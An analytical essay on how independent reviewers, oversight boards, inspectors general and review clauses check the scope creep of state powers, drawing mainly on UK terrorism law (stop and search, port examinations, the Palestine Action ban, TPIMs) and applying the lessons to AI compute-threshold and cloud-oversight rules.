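# Independent reviewers and mandatory evaluation as checks on expanding regulation, and their use in AI compute rules

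## What these reviews are and what they are meant to prevent

Legislatures that grant a government far-reaching powers often arrange for someone to report on how officials use them. This may be a lawyer with access to secret files, a board whose members come from rival parties, or an auditor inside the department that holds the power. Other laws require an evaluation by a certain date without creating a standing post. Most experience with these arrangements comes from counter-terrorism and surveillance law, because secrecy there keeps the public and most legislators from judging for themselves. Since 2023, governments have also adopted AI rules that apply when training a model uses more than a set amount of computing power, and similar reviews could be used to check how those rules are applied.

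These reviews should guard against scope creep, the spread of a power or duty beyond the people, conduct or purpose for which lawmakers adopted it. In the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the US Congress explained that it set up a board to review counter-terrorism programmes because it wanted checks that would hold the government to the purposes for which it had received its powers. *Accountability and Review in the Counter-Terrorist State* (Blackbourn, de Londras and Morgan, 2019), which drew on interviews with policy makers, politicians, practitioners and civil society groups in the United Kingdom, found that reviewers also assess how serious the threat is and whether the response to it is adequate. A reviewer who finds the response too weak may therefore properly recommend a wider power.

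### Four instruments

An independent reviewer is a person outside the government's chain of command who reports regularly on how a law operates and recommends changes, but cannot order them. The United Kingdom has an Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation under *Terrorism Act 2006, Section 36* (2006). The reviewer has clearance to see secret material, according to the reviewer's *About me* page. An oversight board has several members, a statutory duty to review government programmes, and usually rules on quorum and party balance. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five members, no more than three of whom may belong to one party, and three make a quorum.

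An inspector general is an official inside a US government department who audits and investigates it and reports to both its head and Congress. The Congressional Research Service's primer *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*, updated in August 2026, counts 70 such posts across departments and smaller federal bodies. A review clause requires a law's operation to be evaluated by a set date or at set intervals. It can stand alone or be paired with an appointed reviewer, as in *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011, Section 20*, which requires a minister to appoint someone to review that one Act.

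| Instrument | Who appoints the reviewer | What the reviewer may see | Who receives the report | What the government must do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer (UK terrorism law) | Home Secretary | Secret material, through security clearance; Section 36 contains no power to demand documents | Home Secretary | Lay the report before Parliament; Section 36 contains no duty to respond |
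| Oversight board (US) | President, with the Senate's consent | Relevant executive-branch records, including classified ones, but not those on covert action | President and committees of Congress, at least twice a year | No duty to respond in the founding statute |
| Inspector general (US) | President with the Senate's consent (35 posts) or the head of the agency (35 posts) | The agency's records, with few exceptions | Head of the agency and Congress | Decide on audit recommendations within six months |
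| Review clause | Whoever the clause names, often a minister | Depends on the clause | Usually the legislature | Depends on the clause |

None of the four can order a government to give up a power. Inspectors general come closest to being guaranteed an answer. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, the head of an agency must decide on every recommendation in an audit report within six months and complete the resulting action within twelve months of the report. The agency head may still refuse a recommendation, and the only consequence of missing the twelve-month deadline is that the inspector general lists it in the next half-yearly reports. Inspectors general report "particularly serious or flagrant" problems immediately to the agency head, who must send the report to Congress unaltered within seven days.

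Reviewers also differ in their right to see documents, especially those held by private companies. An inspector general can issue a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand, to a company. The oversight board has to ask the Attorney General to issue one, and the Attorney General may refuse if he explains the refusal in writing within 30 days. This difference would matter more for reviews of AI rules than for reviews of surveillance. A surveillance reviewer can learn a great deal from government files alone, but a reviewer of AI rules would often need records that developers and data-centre operators keep.

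It also matters who can remove the reviewer. Early in his second term, President Trump removed 18 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. According to the Congressional Research Service, a court agreed that the removals were improper but did not order reinstatement at that early stage of the case, because the President could remove the same people again after giving notice. In Britain, the executive has less visible ways to control reviews. Blackbourn and colleagues found that it controls when many reviews begin, what they cover, who conducts them and what happens to the results.

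The usefulness of a review clause depends heavily on timing. If the evaluation comes too soon, there is little evidence to assess. If it comes too late, the measure may be so entrenched that changing it seems almost impossible. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, cites a survey in which US federal agencies were more likely to conduct periodic reviews when they had a clear interval to meet. All the agencies reported that such reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time, particularly where the underlying science or technology was changing. This is encouraging, although the agencies were assessing their own work.

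### Courts and sunset clauses

Unlike a reviewer, a court can bind the government. But courts must wait for someone to bring a case, and they rule on whether officials acted lawfully. A reviewer can start without a complainant and can conclude that a lawful power is useless or badly drafted. The UK reviewer, however, cannot investigate a particular incident or provide redress for it.

If nobody acts, a law with a sunset clause lapses on a set date, whereas a law with only a review clause continues whatever the evaluation found. Legislatures sometimes combine the two. The 2011 Act just mentioned, which lets the Home Secretary impose constraints on people she believes to have been involved in terrorism, provided for a reviewer and set a date after which the system needed renewal. The reviewer's duties included advising on whether the system should continue beyond 2016.

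Legislatures can postpone sunset dates, however. Congress created the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of inspectors general, to oversee Covid-19 spending until 2025. It later passed a law that postponed the date to 2034 and extended the committee's remit to new spending. Even an oversight body can expand beyond the emergency it was created for. Congress had a respectable reason in this case, because the committee had developed data analysis capacity that was useful elsewhere.

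### Five routes of scope creep

Scholars of technology use a similar idea, "function creep". Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but nobody had written a paper about the concept. He defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The word "imperceptibly" is useful because each step looks like more of the same, but together the steps produce a different system that nobody debated.

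Powers can spread in at least five ways, which are easier to tell apart with an example. Suppose a law lets police investigating a kidnapping order any hotel that charges more than £200 a night to hand over its guest list.

The simplest route to scope creep is more frequent use. Police issue 20 orders in the first year and 4,000 in the tenth, because officers used to request the list after other leads had failed and now request it on the first morning. An increase in orders does not prove scope creep by itself, since there may be more kidnappings, but here the orders reach thousands of guests whom the legislature never had in mind.

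Next, police lawyers read the unchanged words more widely, deciding that "hotel" includes a flat let through a website, and later a spare room. Real courts also do this, sometimes for good reasons. Leenes recounts how the Dutch Supreme Court read an existing provision protecting an owner's assets to cover electricity, reasoning that electricity has value and people can control, transfer and accumulate it.

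The legislature can expand the statute openly by amending it, adding burglary to the list of crimes and then tax fraud. Copying is less conspicuous. A housing ministry could borrow the guest-list clause for a law on benefit claimants. The original statute would be unchanged, so a reviewer whose remit covers only that statute may have nothing to report.

Finally, a fixed numerical threshold can catch more as the world changes, even if no official does anything. The £200 threshold once applied only to luxury hotels, but after 20 years of inflation it also applies to roadside motels.

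These routes leave different kinds of evidence. An amendment produces a dated public vote. A new interpretation may be recorded only in a confidential legal opinion, which a reviewer needs clearance to see, and growth in use is visible only if someone counts the uses. The evidence about a threshold is outside government, in prices or technology, and people may not think to look there.

### A test for restraint

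Restraint means the narrowing of a power or its use, or a blocked expansion, that can be traced at least partly to a review. Whether a review deserves credit depends on what changed in law or in practice, whether the change followed the review and resembled the reviewer's recommendations, and whether a court ruling, an election or a scandal explains the change better.

In the hotel law example, a reviewer recommends in March that police obtain a judge's approval before they demand a guest list. A court rules in July that orders without such approval are unlawful, and the government accepts the recommendation in December. The judgment is the better explanation for the government's decision, because it left ministers no choice. But the review still deserves some of the credit if the judges relied on the reviewer's findings. Such indirect influence is realistic, as the Independent Reviewer of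 Terrorism Legislation describes the post's influence as working partly through Parliament and the courts. Elections require similar care, because a new government may be carrying out a promise it made before the review existed.

Counting accepted recommendations would be an easier but misleading way to measure a reviewer's influence. Blackbourn and colleagues found that the UK government tends to ignore reviews that call for wholesale change or challenge fundamental propositions. Reviewers who want results therefore have a reason to propose what ministers can accept, possibly what they already intended to do. A long list of accepted proposals may then reflect the reviewer's choice of acceptable proposals more than any influence on policy.

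Blocked expansions are harder to count than repeals, which have a text and a date. An expansion that officials dropped after a reviewer objected may survive only as a draft in a file, and one that they never proposed because they expected an objection leaves no draft. The U.S. Code requires the American oversight board to list each proposal that it advised against and that the government implemented anyway, but does not require it to list proposals that the government abandoned. This makes the board's failures easier to count than its successes. Even so, a blocked expansion should count only where there is evidence that the plan existed and of why it was dropped, such as a clause withdrawn from a bill or a minister's explanation.

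Some expansion is also justified. In the same passage that demanded checks, Congress found that the government "may need additional powers" against terrorism. If kidnappers move from hotels to rented flats, a guest-list law that covers only hotels will fail at its original purpose. The better objection to scope creep is to growth that no longer serves the original purpose, or that nobody has to defend in public. A review can be valuable even when the power ends up wider, provided that it forced the government to justify the expansion.

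### Compute thresholds and cloud oversight

"Compute" means computing power. The total used to train an AI model is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single pieces of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips that each complete 400 trillion operations a second. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer falls under a rule, such as a duty to report the training run or to test the model for dangerous abilities. Legislators like this measure because more compute generally yields a more capable model, and because developers can estimate the figure before training starts. Many developers rent their chips, so governments can also use cloud oversight, which requires the companies that rent out the chips to identify customers, keep records or report large AI workloads.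 These companies already bill by the chip-hour, and total operations can be calculated from chip-hours.

Both kinds of rule target frontier developers, the few companies that train the most powerful models, and critics fear that they could spread to ordinary users. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* favours thresholds but supplies much of the reasoning behind that fear. It says that as compute gets cheaper, the same threshold will capture more developers and models. Two models had passed 10²³ FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time the article was written. It also gives estimates that better algorithms help language models as much as doubling the training budget every nine months would, so a regulator who wants to keep covering the same abilities has a reason to lower the threshold, which brings in smaller developers. Some proposals would also monitor cloud use below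 the threshold to catch companies that split one large run into several small ones, but a provider cannot look for such splitting without examining customers who aren't doing it. Legislators can limit some of this expansion in how they draft a rule. California's legislature amended a 2024 bill, which the governor vetoed, so that a model above the compute threshold was covered only if that compute also cost more than $100 million. It is harder to judge whether lowering a threshold is scope creep, because it may be the only way to keep the rule aimed at the risk lawmakers wrote it to address.

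## The UK Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation

The British post grew out of a law that Parliament meant to be temporary. In November 1974, days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which allowed police to hold suspects for up to a week and ministers to exclude people from Great Britain. MPs had to vote at regular intervals on whether to keep the Act, with little information beyond the Home Secretary's own account of it. The Independent Reviewer's website begins its history of the office with Lord Shackleton, a former Labour minister who reviewed the Act in 1978. Lord Jellicoe reviewed it again in 1983, and from 1984 a reviewer reported every year. Parliament replaced the temporary law with a permanent one, the Terrorism Act 2000. Sixteen years of annual reviews had not ended the emergency powers,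 which is unsurprising because the IRA's campaign continued for most of that time.

### How the office works

Section 36 of the Terrorism Act 2006 requires the Home Secretary to appoint a reviewer. According to the Home Office's *Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation* (2026), the notice for the latest vacancy, the job takes three days a week for a three-year term and pays £202,800 a year. The advertisement in the barristers' magazine Counsel, also titled *Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation*, gives the salary as pro rata, adds that the term may be extended "subject to satisfactory appraisals", and describes the post as reporting to the Home Secretary. The department that holds the powers therefore has a say in whether their reviewer stays, which is awkward even if nobody abuses it.

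Jonathan Hall, a barrister, held the post from May 2019 to November 2026. In his seventh annual report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Hall (2026) said he worked mainly from his own chambers, used office space in the Home Office when he needed it, and often talked to counter-terrorism police, campaign groups and academics. Section 36 gives the reviewer no power to demand documents, so he relied on cooperation to see secret material.

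Hall learned a great deal this way. He read every report by the volunteers who inspect the cells where police hold terrorism suspects, and he sat in on a hearing at which police asked to detain three people for longer. When he asked about the only case in 2024 in which police had delayed a suspect's access to a solicitor, they explained their reasons and he accepted them. But he wrote that he did not know why Greater Manchester Police had put up 10 of Great Britain's 12 terrorism cordons that year. More than a year after the government promised national figures on searches of suspected terrorists, he still had figures only for the Metropolitan Police.

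Ministers also control when Parliament sees the results. The Home Secretary must lay a report before Parliament "as soon as" she is satisfied that it will not prejudice a criminal case, but the law sets no fixed deadline. Hall usually delivered a draft in November so that officials could check it for accuracy and security, and expected publication early the following year. His report on 2022 came out in November 2024 and his report on 2023 in July 2025. He said he regretted the delays, which meant that MPs waited almost three years for his view of how police had used a power in January 2022.

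The Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 added further terrorism laws to the reviewer's remit and gave the reviewer more choice over which to examine each year, while keeping the yearly report on the Terrorism Act 2000. It also allowed the Home Secretary to set up a Privacy and Civil Liberties Board to advise and assist the reviewer. David Cameron's government had announced a board on the American model in July 2014, as one of the safeguards accompanying an emergency law on keeping phone and internet records, which Parliament passed within days. The 2015 Act did not require the Home Secretary to create the board, and none has, so ministers had the benefit of promising a safeguard when they needed votes without ever being subject to it.

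Rupert Jones, a former judge of the Upper Tribunal, succeeded Hall in November 2026. The reviewer's website lists him as the fifth person in the post, counting from Lord Carlile's appointment in 2001. He also took over Hall's second post, held since 2024, reviewing the laws against hostile states. Jones promised to have regard to liberty, security, fairness and effectiveness, according to LBC's *New terror laws watchdog vows to pay attention to ‘liberty and security’*. The succession left no long gap, whereas the post had been empty for six months before Hall's appointment in 2019, as Police Professional's *New terror watchdog appointed after six-month vacancy* reported.

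### Stop and search without suspicion

Section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000 let a senior police officer authorise searches across an area for up to 28 days. A constable there could search anyone for articles connected with terrorism without suspecting them of anything. From February 2001, the Metropolitan Police repeatedly renewed an authorisation covering the whole of London. In September 2003, police searched Kevin Gillan, a student on his way to protest at an arms fair, and Pennie Quinton, a journalist there to film the protest. The public learned of these repeated authorisations only through the court case that followed.

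Lord Carlile, a Liberal Democrat peer and barrister who was the reviewer from 2001 to 2011, thought the power was necessary but that the police used it far too often. From 2006 he wrote in every annual report that they could use it less and that he expected them to, but the number of uses rose.

| Year | Searches under section 44 | What Carlile or the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2004/05 | 33,177 | |
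| 2005/06 | 44,545 | |
| 2006/07 | 37,000 | Carlile calls for less use in his report of May 2006 |
| 2007/08 | 117,278 | Carlile reports that none of the many thousands of searches had ever related to a terrorism offence |
| 2009/10 | 101,248 | The European Court of Human Rights rules against the UK in January 2010 |

In *Gillan and Quinton v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights held that the search power was so broad, and had so few safeguards, that it breached the right to private life. The UK had cited the reviewer as one of the safeguards. The judges replied that he could only report on the general operation of the law and could not cancel or change an authorisation. They also noted that his repeated calls for police to use the power less had not been enough. They still relied on his findings as evidence of how police had used it, including his complaint that officers were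 searching people who had no realistic chance of being terrorists.

The ruling became final in June 2010. In July the new Home Secretary, Theresa May, stopped police from using section 44 to search individuals without reasonable suspicion, and Parliament later repealed the section. The replacement requires a senior officer to reasonably suspect that an act of terrorism will take place. Police in Great Britain first used the new power in September 2017, after a bomb partly exploded on a train at Parsons Green in London.

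Most of the credit for this restraint belongs to the court. Carlile never asked Parliament to abolish the power, and searches roughly tripled between 2006/07 and 2007/08 while he was calling for fewer. The coalition that took office in May 2010 had also promised to restore civil liberties, so it may have acted even without a final judgment. Carlile deserves some credit because the court drew on his evidence. He may also deserve some for the fall in searches that began before the judgment, when the Metropolitan Police started confining the power to particular places in 2009. His reports were more useful to judges than they had been in persuading ministers and chief constables directly.

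A fall in the use of a power can also be mistaken for a success of oversight. Section 43 of the same Act lets police search people they reasonably suspect of being terrorists. Hall found that the Metropolitan Police used it 524 times in 2020 and 71 times in 2024, though no review had narrowed it. When he asked why, he heard that officers were carrying out fewer searches of every kind and had lost confidence in using the powers.

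### Examinations at ports

Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000 lets police question travellers at ports and airports to find out whether they appear to be involved in terrorism. Here too, officers need no suspicion. Travellers have no right to silence, and Hall reported that almost everyone police stop must hand over their phones and PINs.

David Anderson, the barrister who succeeded Carlile, raised 14 elements of this power in 2011, his first year in the post. By 2016, he counted 13 that had changed. Some of the most important changes came in a 2014 Act, which cut the longest permitted examination from nine hours to six and required police to formally detain anyone they examine for more than an hour. Detention gives the traveller extra rights and adds to the officer's paperwork.

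Anderson was assessing his own work, and a change to an element may not be the one a reviewer wanted. The dates support him, however. Parliament passed the 2014 Act before the UK Supreme Court upheld the power in 2015, and five years before the Strasbourg court found fault with the older version, so no court had forced the government to act. But the government had its own reasons to listen to Anderson. Ministers knew from the *Gillan* ruling that a court could find against a power that needs no suspicion, and a challenge to Schedule 7 was already under way. Schedule 7 is still a much stronger case of restraint by a reviewer than section 44.

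According to Hall, the number of people police examined fell by 93% in ten years, from 35,004 in 2014 to 11,876 in 2018 and 2,501 in 2024. He attributes the limit on overuse mainly to the small number of officers at the ports, but also to better targeting and the extra administration since 2014. Reviews also seem to have had some effect on officers. All the border officers he spoke to knew his critical report on Ernest Moret, a French publisher whom police stopped in London in 2023.

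The people police do stop face a more intrusive power than before. Police detained about 15% of the people they examined in 2018 (1,836 people) and 63% in 2024 (1,568 people). Hall links this rise to phones, which now hold more data and take longer to copy. He also writes that examinations now most often last between three and four hours, but in his own table 37% ended within an hour and 17% took between three and four. The longer examinations are still common enough to cause concern.

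The power's benefits also come mainly from searching phones. Hall lists several people convicted after police found evidence on their devices at an airport, including a man who had bomb-making instructions and another who had sent money to a fighter in Syria. He considers the power justified, but thinks it arguable that the search for data is distorting a power that Parliament designed for face-to-face questioning. When he wrote, Parliament was considering the government's Crime and Policing Bill, which would extend the power by letting police keep a seized device for 14 days instead of seven and extract data linked to it from the cloud.

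The number of examinations fell steeply while each one came to cover more of a person's life, so the headline figure does not show this growth. Nobody publishes how many phones police copy or keep. The government does publish how often police take fingerprints and DNA at ports, although, as Hall points out, a phone may reveal much more. He asked police to start collecting figures on downloads and seizures, and to consider counting repeat examinations of the same person, which civil society groups often complain about. He was also "entirely sceptical" that police could consistently review or delete copied data every ten years once it had spread across many local and national systems.

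His work on ethnicity shows what a reviewer can learn from partial data. In 2024 police in Great Britain detained 65% of the Asian travellers they examined and 66% of the White ones, so he saw no sign of discrimination in decisions to detain. It was harder to tell whether police had chosen fairly whom to examine, because that would require knowing the ethnic make-up of everyone who passed through the ports.

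### When damage to property counts as terrorism

The scope of all these powers depends on the legal definition of terrorism. Under section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2000, terrorism generally means using or threatening one of several kinds of serious harm to influence a government or intimidate the public, for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. These harms include "serious damage to property", so an organisation can qualify as terrorist even if it has never tried to hurt anyone.

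Earlier terrorism law referred to violence for political ends. Lord Lloyd, a judge who reviewed it in 1996, was concerned among other things about serious damage by animal rights extremists, and the government wanted the new law to cover novel threats such as hacking and water contamination. The 2000 Act lists serious violence against a person and serious damage to property as separate kinds of harm, so the damage need not involve violence. Hall suggests the wording might cover pouring a can of paint very slowly over an artwork. The Act does not define "serious damage", and Hall found no court ruling on what the phrase means. In ordinary criminal law, judges have counted flooding a police cell and putting water-soluble paint on a pavement as damage. If "damage" has the same meaning in the Act, only the word "serious" limits which damage counts, and it is unclear whether seriousness depends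 on the repair bill, lost profits, the danger to bystanders or the sum of many small attacks.

In a 2007 review of the definition, Carlile defended including property damage. His examples were threats to bomb schools at weekends, when they are empty, and attacks on gas or electricity mains that could do economic damage across the country. Hall agrees that it would be "unthinkable" to exclude all property damage. But Carlile's examples, though good, show only that some of it should count, because both involve either explosives or harm to a large population, and most costly vandalism involves neither.

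Reviewers have had little success in narrowing the definition of terrorism. Carlile recommended in 2007 that an act aimed at a government should count only if the person meant to intimidate that government, not merely influence it. Anderson made a similar proposal in 2014, that the person must mean to coerce, compel or undermine the government. He worried that the existing words could cover a campaigner who publishes a religious objection to vaccination, if officials judged the publication a serious danger to public health. Ministers adopted neither proposal, and the word "influence" is still in the Act. They did accept Carlile's recommendation to add racial causes to the list, and Parliament added them in 2008. The only advice on the definition that changed the text widened it, though three recommendations are too few to prove a pattern.

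In his April 2026 report Hall set out ways in which Parliament could narrow the property limb if it wished, without recommending any of them:

- Require the damage to put life or limb at risk, which might include foreseeable danger to police or to owners who intervene.
- Set a minimum value, or require damage serious enough to carry a heavy sentence, for example three years in prison.
- Require a particular method, such as an explosion or some other violence.
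- Require a connection to national security, such as damage to a military base.
- Exclude protest that does not endanger anyone.

A minimum value of damage is the easiest of these to apply, but it would cover vandalism that is expensive to repair and miss a power line attack that is cheap to repair, and inflation would erode it like any fixed threshold. Requiring danger to life would exclude painting a bridge but, on a strict reading, would also exclude a carefully timed attack on an empty substation, which is close to what worried Carlile. The exclusion for protest most directly addresses the complaint about civil liberties but is the hardest to draft. Hall tentatively separates damage that expresses a view, such as paint on a bridge, from "direct action" that tries to stop someone else's business.

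Hall also questioned who should decide whether an ordinary offence, such as criminal damage, had a connection with terrorism. After a jury convicts, prosecutors can ask for a heavier sentence on that ground, and in England and Wales the judge alone rules on it. Hall thought it arguable that the question is too important to leave to a judge when the connection rests only on property damage. The issue soon arose in practice. In June 2026 a judge jailed four activists for a raid on a factory near Bristol after finding a terrorist connection, as Shehadi (2026) reported in *Ban on 'violent' Palestine Action is lawful, UK Court of Appeal rules*.

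### The ban on Palestine Action

The activists belonged to Palestine Action, a group founded in 2020 that attacked companies it linked to Israel's armed forces, especially the Israeli defence firm Elbit Systems. In June 2025 members broke into a Royal Air Force base and did £7 million of damage to aircraft, according to The Times of Israel's *8 Palestine Action activists convicted over attack on UK defense company* (2026). The Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, responded with an order banning the group under the Terrorism Act 2000. The High Court's *R(Ammori) v SSHD* (2026) records that she laid the order before Parliament on 30 June, the Commons approved it on 2 July and the Lords on 3 July, and it came into force on 5 July. The same order banned two other organisations, so MPs could not vote on Palestine Action separately.

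Banning a group makes it a crime to belong to it or invite support for it, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Displaying an article that arouses reasonable suspicion of support also becomes an offence. By June 2026 police had arrested more than 3,300 people at protests, many for holding a sign, and prosecutors had charged more than 700, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K.’s ban on Palestine Action under terror legislation was lawful* (2026). None had been convicted, because the courts had put the cases on hold. Hall counted only two charges for displaying such articles in all of 2024.

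Huda Ammori, a co-founder of Palestine Action, challenged the ban on the group, and the High Court ruled in her favour in February 2026. In its judgment, as quoted in The National's *UK's Palestine Action ban is unlawful, High Court rules* (2026), the court accepted that a very small number of the group's actions were terrorism, but held that they had not reached the "level, scale and persistence" that would justify a ban. It also found that the Home Secretary had breached her own policy on when to ban a group, and that the ban interfered too much with free expression and assembly. At the later appeal, Ammori's barrister told the Supreme Court that the government had assessed three of the group's 385 actions over five years as terrorism, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026).

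Liberty, a civil rights organisation, considered the point about policy hugely important. Because the definition covers so much, the minister's choice of which groups to ban keeps the law within bounds. Liberty argued that the High Court had done exactly what Jack Straw, the Home Secretary who took the 2000 Act through Parliament, had promised it would.

Five Court of Appeal judges reversed the decision in June (*Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, 2026). They held that the High Court had erred on both the policy and the balance with protest rights, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v R (Ammori)* (2026) explains. They thought it had allowed the Home Secretary too little latitude. The Lady Chief Justice, Sue Carr, described Palestine Action as a covert organisation with secret cells, though she accepted that the ban could discourage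 people from lawful support for the Palestinian cause. The Supreme Court agreed in July to hear an appeal, as The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action founder allowed to appeal proscription in Supreme Court* (2026) reported. It heard the case in early November but had not ruled by 3 December, and the ban remained in force.

So far the courts have considered the minister's discretion and left the definition as wide as it was. It is therefore debatable whether the ban is scope creep. Lord Lloyd's concern about animal rights extremists suggests that some of those behind the 2000 Act foresaw its use against single-cause saboteurs, but they are much less likely to have foreseen thousands of arrests over placards. If the Supreme Court sides with the government, courts will be willing to enforce few limits on the minister's discretion. Hall had already observed that judges only lightly question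 a government's factual assessment of national security threats.

### A reviewer with opinions

Hall publicly supported the ban on Palestine Action. Jewish News' *Former judge Rupert Jones replaces Jonathan Hall KC as terror laws watchdog* reports that in 2025 he called the group an organisation of "serious saboteurs" and argued that ordinary criminal law would not work against its funding, training and recruitment. His annual report of April 2026 contains no such finding, though press readers could easily take his remarks for an official one. He discusses the property limb there as a matter of principle and leaves the ban and the subsequent arrests to the next year's report.

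Hall had a reason to wait, since several court cases were pending, but the delay in publication made matters worse. He was writing before the High Court hearing of November 2025, and his report came out more than two months after the judgment. Parliament received his analysis of the property limb almost ten months after voting on the ban.

Critics of Hall's independence can also point to his presence at meetings of the Proscription Review Group, which the Home Office chairs and which advises the Home Secretary on bans. He attended almost all of them from 2019 and wrote that the level of debate and internal challenge impressed him. Attending let him hear officials' arguments, which a reviewer who reads the file afterwards may miss. But it also meant that he would review decisions after watching officials prepare them without publicly objecting, and that he would meet those officials again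 a few weeks later. The meetings are private, so the public cannot check his favourable assessment of them.

Hall answered part of this criticism in an interview after he left, The Jewish Chronicle's *Israel-obsessed MPs are threat to Britain, warns terror adviser*. He said that to explain terrorism law in a way that means something to people, "you've actually got to have a view." He was partly right. A reviewer who refuses to comment on the most disputed use of the law in years gives little help to people trying to judge it, and few people outside government had seen as much of the evidence as Hall. But explaining a ban is different from endorsing it before reviewing it. Once he had told the public that the ban was right, a later report in its favour would have persuaded few of its opponents.

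His record suggests he was willing to disagree with the Home Office. He warned that the law might let ministers ban a group for propaganda that had never encouraged anyone, without proof that the group knew the propaganda could do so. He worried that holding a sign reading "I oppose the proscription of Palestine Action" might be an offence, and proposed a narrower reading of the law to protect people who did so. He also asked for wider powers, including a simpler way to make suspects give up their phone PINs, and governments were slow to act on that too. When he stepped down, he said he had become "arrogant" after years of requests for his advice, according to Jewish News' *Sally Rooney ‘chose to censor herself,’ says outgoing government anti-terror advisor*. That admission is an argument for fixed terms, but the government had extended his by 18 months, according to *Appointment extension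 of Jonathan Hall KC as independent reviewer*.

The eight convictions in December 2026 give some support to each side of the dispute. A jury found the activists guilty over a June 2024 raid on a factory in Kent, one of the three incidents the government had classed as terrorism. The verdicts were for burglary, criminal damage and, in six cases, violent disorder, which supports the High Court's remark that the general criminal law remained available. But Hall's argument was about the people who fund, train and recruit for such raids, and these verdicts do not settle whether prosecutors could have used ordinary law against them.

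### Terrorism law outside terrorism

Terrorism offences are already used to convict people who are not terrorists. Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three children at a dance class in Southport in 2024, was also convicted of having an Al Qaeda manual, although the authorities did not class his attack as terrorism. Daniel Khalife, who spied for Iran, was convicted of collecting information about special forces soldiers that could be useful to a terrorist. Neither offence requires a terrorist motive. Hall expects prosecutors to keep using them in such cases, and thinks this could confuse the public about what terrorism law is for.

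Parliament has also begun to place duties on people who are not suspected of anything. Under the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025, which is due to take effect in 2027, those who run premises for 200 or more people, or events for 800 or more, must prepare for an attack. Hall told Parliament that he was unclear whether the principle or the particular duties could be justified. Parliament still passed the Act, though ministers had considerably refined the duties since earlier drafts. The Act is the closest parallel to a compute rule in his report, because it imposes costs on lawful businesses and applies only above a set size. A reviewer used to assessing police powers would need different evidence to judge it, mainly about what compliance costs and whether it makes anyone safer.

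Hall's most pointed warning was about copying terrorism law to deal with other crimes. In the Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Bill, which became law in December 2025, the government adapted measures from terrorism law for use against people-smuggling gangs. One of its models was the offence of possessing material likely to be useful to a terrorist. Offences of this kind are unusual because they apply before anyone has carried out an attack, and sometimes before anyone has planned one. Parliament accepted them because of the scale of the harm that terrorists can do. Hall described such offences as "escaping the ranch", and feared that measures enacted for serious threats to national security would become normal for general crime and then prove impossible to remove.

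The reviewer could raise the alarm because he happened to notice that the new immigration offences resembled terrorism offences, but his remit did not extend to them. When police use the original offence against a suspected terrorist, he can ask them why and report the answer to Parliament. Immigration law has no equivalent reviewer to question how police use the copied offence.

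## Reviews commissioned to settle disputes over new UK powers

Ministers can also ask the reviewer for a one-off report, and David Anderson wrote five of these in his second term, from 2014 to 2017. *Shades of Independent Review*, his essay on those years, says that in every case politicians wanted a way out of a conflict. His reports on deporting suspects to countries that promised not to mistreat them and on stripping people of citizenship changed little, because officials had stopped using the first power and had not yet used the second. His reports on relocating terrorism suspects, on surveillance law and on bulk data collection dealt with active disputes between politicians who needed each other's votes, and Parliament legislated soon after each one.

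### Relocating terrorism suspects

From 2005 to 2011, ministers could use "control orders" to restrict people they suspected of terrorism. They moved 23 of these people, with their families if they wished, to towns up to three hours' travel from home. Liberty called this "internal exile". The Conservative-Liberal Democrat coalition dropped the relocation power in 2011, when it replaced control orders with milder Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (TPIMs). Nobody had absconded while relocated, but two people under TPIMs did, one in 2012 and one in 2013. According to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *TPIMs in 2013* (2014), they were a fifth of everyone who had been under a TPIM by March 2014. No TPIM was in force by then.

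Labour, then in opposition, used the escapes to attack the government, and the coalition parties could not agree on a remedy. On 11 September 2014 the Prime Minister, his Liberal Democrat deputy and the Home Secretary asked Anderson whether banning suspects from particular places would be enough, or whether ministers needed to be able to relocate them again. In the six days before he answered, Anderson questioned the Home Office, MI5 and the police, read internal reviews of the escapes and reread every High Court judgment on relocation, including the secret ones. He concluded that a ban on visiting other places could not stop a suspect from meeting dangerous associates in his own neighbourhood, and recommended restoring relocation within statutory limits.

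He combined this with advice that would make TPIMs harder to impose. His essay associates ten recommendations with the classified report, but the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *TPIMs in 2014* (2015) places them in his public report of March 2014. In March he had advised bringing relocation back only if operations required it, so the September report seems mainly to have settled that question. The government accepted nearly all of the ten, and the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 made these changes:

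- The Home Secretary could move a suspect up to 200 miles from home.
- She had to be satisfied that the person was more likely than not to have been involved in terrorism, whereas reasonable belief had previously been enough.
- A narrower definition of "terrorism-related activity" excluded people with only a remote connection to terrorism.
- She could require suspects to attend meetings intended to deradicalise them.

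Anderson also wanted to require the Home Secretary to prove a suspect's involvement to a court. Theresa May, still Home Secretary, refused. In *The Government Response to the Report by David Anderson Q.C.* (Home Office, 2015), she argued that she was best placed to decide because she understood the wider threat, and that judges should review whether she had acted reasonably and proportionately. She also refused to bar prosecutors from using what suspects said in the compulsory meetings.

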